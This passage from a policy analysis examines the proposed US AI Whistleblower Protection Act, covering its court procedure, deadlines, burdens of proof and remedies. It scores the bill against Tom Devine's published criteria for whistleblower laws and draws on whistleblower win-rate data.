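That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the law uneven. OSHA still uses the broader wording, and many other appeals courts have used it too, including the one covering California. In November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to review the new ruling, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). An AI worker in New York might have a slightly harder case than one in San Francisco. Almost 14 years after losing his job, Murray had won before a jury and in the Supreme Court but still had no award he could keep.

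### Moving to federal court

If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not delayed the case in bad faith, she can take it to a federal district court. Either side can demand a jury. The court considers the case afresh and is not bound by an unfavourable finding from OSHA's investigators. The department's position is that this option ends once it issues a final decision, even if that is long after the 180 days. A worker whose case is going badly at the department therefore risks losing the option if she waits for the result.

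The bill's time limits for going to court are awkwardly drafted. A worker cannot sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after she knew, or should have known, the important facts. The bill also bars any action after ten years. Read literally, the claim expires at the earlier of the six- and three-year limits, so a worker who knows at once why she lost her job has three years. But that reading makes the ten-year limit redundant, because every claim would already have expired by six years. The ten-year limit has a purpose only if late discovery can extend the time, for instance when a worker learns after seven years that a former employer has been blacklisting her. A worker is safer assuming that the shorter limit applies.

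More seriously, the bill expressly applies the AIR21 burdens of proof only to complaints at the Labor Department. Its provisions on court actions cover only juries and time limits, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly applies the same burdens in court. On the bill's text alone, an employer could argue that a worker who moves to court faces a stricter test, such as proving that she would have kept her job if she had said nothing. A judge would have good reason to reject this, since it would penalise workers for the department's delays. The sponsors could easily prevent the argument by adding a sentence like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley.

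### What a successful worker would receive

Under the bill, a worker who wins is entitled to reinstatement with the seniority she would have had, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, which include litigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable lawyers' fees. The department or court may add any other appropriate remedy. Under similar laws, such remedies have included damages for emotional distress and, when the two sides could no longer work together, future pay in place of reinstatement. Ronickher and Rothberg contrast this with California's SB 53, which does not expressly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. Under the AIR21 procedure, a worker who complains frivolously or in bad faith pays at most $1,000 toward the employer's legal fees.

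A hypothetical engineer who earns $300,000 a year and is out of work for 18 months after a protected disclosure would lose $450,000 in salary, which the bill would double to $900,000 before interest. If she earned $100,000 elsewhere during that time, OSHA would deduct it, apparently before doubling the rest, because the bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed". That would leave her with $700,000.

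Now suppose the worker again earned nothing elsewhere, but the company also cancelled $2 million of her vested equity. If the court orders the company to restore the shares, she ends up $450,000 better off than if she had kept her job, leaving aside interest and other damages. If the court finds their value too speculative and awards nothing for them, she has lost $2.45 million and received $900,000, leaving her $1.55 million worse off despite winning. The court might treat shares that would have vested during the 18 months differently, counting them as back pay and doubling their value, because OSHA counts lost bonuses and profit-sharing contributions as back pay.

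The bill offers whistleblowers no reward, unlike the SEC, which has paid them more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. The SEC pays an award only after it wins more than $1 million in penalties from the wrongdoer. That model would not easily fit the bill's danger clause, because a company that has broken no law would owe no penalty.

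## How the bill measures up to Devine's standards

Tom Devine has made no known public statements about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act or about AI whistleblowers in general, but he has published criteria for whistleblower laws for about two decades. By those criteria, the bill is strong on access to a jury and on compensation, and weak on deadlines and on warnings to the public.

### What his organisation has supported

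The endorsement and the June 2025 letter show that the Government Accountability Project wants the bill passed soon, but not whether it thinks the text could be better. The organisation has asked for specific changes to other bills. When Congress was considering a bill on the board that hears federal employees' appeals, the group made ten recommendations and the drafters accepted nine, according to the group's *Legislative Initiatives*. It has apparently published no recommended changes to the AI bill.

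It later set a condition in a letter to congressional leaders, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which it signed on 2 December 2025 with nine other organisations and seven individuals, including Daniel Kokotajlo. The signatories "strongly support" the bill but oppose trading it for an override of state AI laws. The House discussion draft of June 2026 combines whistleblower protections with such an override, so the organisation could hardly support that draft without contradicting the letter.

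The signatories argue that whistleblower rights mean little without AI laws whose violation a worker could report. This is a good argument about state whistleblower statutes, most of which protect only reports of illegality, but it is less convincing about Grassley's bill, which covers both breaches of federal law and dangers that break no law. Overriding state AI laws would barely change which warnings the bill protects, though fewer officials would have the power to act on them.

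### Devine's checklist

Devine was publishing criteria by 2006, when he wrote *International Best Practices for Whistleblower Policies at Intergovernmental Organizations*. Devine and Walden (2013) set out 20 criteria for whistleblower laws and policies generally in *International Best Practices for Whistleblower Policies*. They call token laws "cardboard shields" and consider them worse than no law, because an employee takes a risk thinking the law protects her, and then a tribunal formally approves the retaliation, which damages her career further.

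In *Are whistleblowing laws working?*, Feinstein, Devine and colleagues (2021) revised the list and scored national laws against it. The United States met 16 of the 20 criteria, the same number as Australia and the European Union's whistleblower directive. According to the study, the criteria are not equally important, and American law fails some fundamental ones despite its score. The number of criteria the AI bill meets would therefore be a poor measure of its strength.

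Neither Devine nor his organisation appears to have compared the bill with the checklist. The verdicts below are inferences from the published criteria and the bill's text, and Devine might dispute some of them.

### Warnings, recipients and contracts

Devine wants the law to cover illegality, gross waste, mismanagement, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. He argues that loopholes tend to deny protection when the public or the worker needs it most. The bill meets his standard on dangers but only partly on the rest, because it leaves out mismanagement, abuse of authority and most breaches of state law. Devine's wording might protect an employee who reports a skipped safety test, because it covers mismanagement, but the bill may not.

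The bill clearly meets Devine's standard on the worker's state of mind. Feinstein and colleagues object to laws that require "good faith", because employers then make the whistleblower's motives the issue. The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so a researcher who reports a real danger partly out of resentment over a missed promotion would still be protected.

The 2021 criteria for who may receive a disclosure would protect a public disclosure where it is the only way to prevent or address serious misconduct. The bill does not meet this standard because it never protects disclosures to the press. Devine and his co-authors may apply the standard more leniently, since they list the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as an example of good practice on this point, although it also protects only reports to federal agencies, Congress and people within the company.

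Devine also wants laws to state that they cover "duty speech", meaning reports a worker makes as part of her job. Devine and Walden say that most retaliation follows such reports. This matters at AI companies, where safety evaluators are paid to find dangers and report them to managers. The bill's phrase "any lawful act" probably covers an evaluator's report, but an employer could argue that she was only doing her job. An explicit sentence covering duty speech would prevent that argument.

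The bill largely meets Devine's standard on gag orders. Devine is concerned that a contract or company policy could override the law and silence people in advance, and section 3(c) prevents this for protected disclosures. Federal employees have stronger protection, because a government agency may not enforce an NDA unless the NDA itself states that whistleblower rights take precedence. Feinstein and colleagues cite this rule as good practice. The bill would not require AI companies to include such a statement in their NDAs.

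### The hearing and the rules of proof

Devine and Walden insist on access to court because, in their experience, hearings before administrative boards have often been "traps, both in perception and reality". The bill meets this standard by letting a worker whose complaint is delayed take it to a jury. The Government Accountability Project made a similar right for federal employees one of its main legislative aims. The bill would give an engineer at an AI company better access to court than federal law then gave a government scientist who raised the same warning.

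The bill also meets Devine's standard for the burden of proof, at least at the Labor Department. Devine supports the "contributing factor" test because the rules that federal employees faced before 1989 made winning "hopelessly unrealistic". It is unclear from the bill's text whether the same burdens would apply in court. Even if they did, a worker in New York might not get everything Devine wants. Feinstein and colleagues regard the test as met if whistleblowing affected the decision "in any way", but the Second Circuit rejected very similar wording in Trevor Murray's case.

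The bill most clearly falls short of Devine's standards on its filing deadline. He wants whistleblowers to have at least six months, and preferably a year, because most do not learn of their rights within the 30 to 60 days that some laws allow. The procedure the bill adopts gives them 90 days, compared with 180 under Sarbanes-Oxley.

Feinstein and colleagues say that few criteria matter more in practice than interim relief. Without it, an employer loses little by dragging out the case while the worker runs out of money. The bill provides some interim relief through OSHA's early reinstatement orders, but a worker may be unable to enforce one. If she moves her case to court, the bill's remedies are available only after she wins. Until then, she would have to ask the judge for an ordinary injunction, which is hard to get in an employment case. The bill formally meets this standard, but many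 workers may not get interim relief.

### Compensation and personal liability

Devine wants compensation to cover every consequence of the retaliation, including indirect and future losses, so that whistleblowers do not "lose by winning". The bill meets this standard, and its double back pay goes beyond what he asks for. The main doubt is whether it covers lost equity.

The bill is less certain to cover lawyers' fees. Devine and Walden want the employer to pay the worker's legal fees even when it gives in before a ruling, because those fees often exceed a year's salary. The bill awards fees to a "prevailing" worker, and federal courts generally do not consider someone to have prevailed if she gets what she wanted because the other side gave in voluntarily. An AI company might therefore reinstate a researcher shortly before judgment and then refuse to pay her lawyers.

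Devine also wants managers who retaliate to be personally liable, preferably for punitive damages, because otherwise they "have nothing to lose by doing the dirty work of harassment". The bill is unclear on this. Its definition of an employer includes "any officer, employee, contractor", which suggests that a worker could bring a claim against her manager. The bill also requires the Labor Department to notify every person named in a complaint. But the definition covers only those who pay the worker for her work, and managers do not usually pay their staff themselves. The bill does not mention punitive damages.

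### The remaining criteria

The bill fails most of the other tests on the 2021 list.

| Criterion | What Devine's list asks for | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to break the law | Protection for a worker who rejects an illegal order | Fails: it covers reports and help with investigations, but not refusals |
| Spillover retaliation | Protection for people about to report, or mistaken for whistleblowers | Fails: it mentions neither |
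| People beyond the workforce | Protection for contractors, volunteers, job applicants and relatives | Partly passes: it adds only contractors |
| Identity | Confidential channels, and notice before exposure | Fails: it has no such provisions |
| Support | Free help, and notices telling workers their rights | Partly passes: OSHA investigates for free, but employers need not post notices |
| Voluntary dispute resolution | A neutral decision-maker whom both sides choose | Unclear: it bars forced arbitration but offers no alternative |
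| Transfer | A new post away from the manager who retaliated | Unclear: a court might order one as an "appropriate remedy" |
| Corrective action | An investigation, with a public report and the whistleblower's comments | Fails: nobody has to act on a warning |
| Review | Regular public checks on whether the law works | Fails: it requires none |

The bill forbids blacklisting but leaves a gap for job applicants. If an AI company turns down a researcher because she reported her previous employer to Congress, it has apparently not broken the bill's rule, because it has never paid her and so is not her "employer". Few companies build the most capable models, so a researcher whom two or three of them will not hire may have to leave the field.

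The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* calls the legislation "a best-practices whistleblower bill". That is fair for the jury right and the remedies, but too generous for the whole bill by Devine's checklist. Sayidali and colleagues more accurately say that the bill gets most things right but still has significant gaps.

### How often whistleblowers win

Even under laws that Devine rates highly, most whistleblowers whose cases reach a decision lose. Feinstein and colleagues examined American rulings on private-sector workers from 2018 and on federal employees under the Whistleblower Protection Act from 2016.

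| Group | Wins among all decisions | Wins among decisions on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| US private-sector workers | 5 of 29 (17%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| US federal employees | 7 of 100 (7%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |

The private-sector numbers are too small to give a precise rate. If those 16 cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 59%. The difference between the two columns may be more informative, because 13 of the 29 private-sector workers lost on procedure, without a ruling on whether their employers had retaliated. Missing a deadline is one way to lose on procedure, so the bill's 90-day limit could matter as much as its favourable burden of proof.

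These figures also leave out settlements. In fiscal 2018 OSHA found illegal retaliation in under 3% of its formal determinations, but 19.6% of whistleblowers obtained relief when settlements are counted. Employers have reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, which leaves the weaker or more doubtful ones for a judge. A low win rate is therefore only limited evidence that a law is bad.

The study's data also do not clearly show that meeting more of the criteria helps whistleblowers win. Serbia met 15 of the 20 criteria, and whistleblowers there won 80% of 15 decisions. The United States met 16, but fewer than 10% won. Norway met only one, yet its single recorded whistleblower succeeded, perhaps because the country's general employment law is strong. Across all 37 countries in the study, whistleblowers won 80 of 379 decisions on the merits, or 21%.

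Devine's best evidence concerns the burden of proof. Devine and Walden report that the annual success rate on the merits rose from between 1% and 5% to between 25% and 33% after the United States changed its rules. The 2021 study gives a lower range for the later period, 10% to 30%, and notes that other factors may have contributed. The federal employees' 11% is near the bottom of even that range. The change probably helped, but by less than Devine and Walden's 2013 figures suggest.

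### The case against the stricter criteria

The most practical objection to a more demanding bill is that it might never pass. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes protections like Grassley's as "minimally burdensome" and values their bipartisan appeal. Some Republican sponsors could withdraw their support if the bill made managers personally liable for damages or protected leaks to the press, and it has stalled even without those provisions.

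Devine's argument about cardboard shields is a partial answer, since a weak law can lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. His organisation, the Government Accountability Project, took that view of a whistleblower law in the Canadian province of Prince Edward Island. It found that the law partly met only three of the 20 criteria and said it would be "duty bound" to warn whistleblowers against using it. The AI bill is much stronger. A worker who used it would have a real chance of compensation if she knew about the 90 days and reported only to the listed recipients.

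Some of the criteria also fit AI companies badly. Devine wants employers to publish their reports on whistleblowers' allegations, and considers secret reforms "an oxymoron". But a public report on poorly protected model weights could help someone steal them if the company had not fully fixed the problem. A confidential report to a regulator would be safer, although the public could not check whether the company had acted.

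Disclosures to the press raise the same difficulty. Under the European directive, as the Government Accountability Project summarises it, workers may go straight to the media if they reasonably believe that the public faces a severe threat, or that retaliation or the destruction of evidence is imminent. Congress could add a similar compromise that excludes technical details that would help others cause harm.

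Personal liability also has drawbacks. A manager who might have to pay damages personally could hesitate to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a safety concern, however poor that person's work. Companies might promise to cover their managers' damages, which would remove much of the deterrent.

The 90-day limit is much harder to defend. The bill already lets some workers go to court years after the retaliation, so the risk that evidence will fade is a weak reason for a short first deadline. Extending that deadline to 180 days would match Sarbanes-Oxley and roughly meet Devine's minimum, without revealing any trade secrets.
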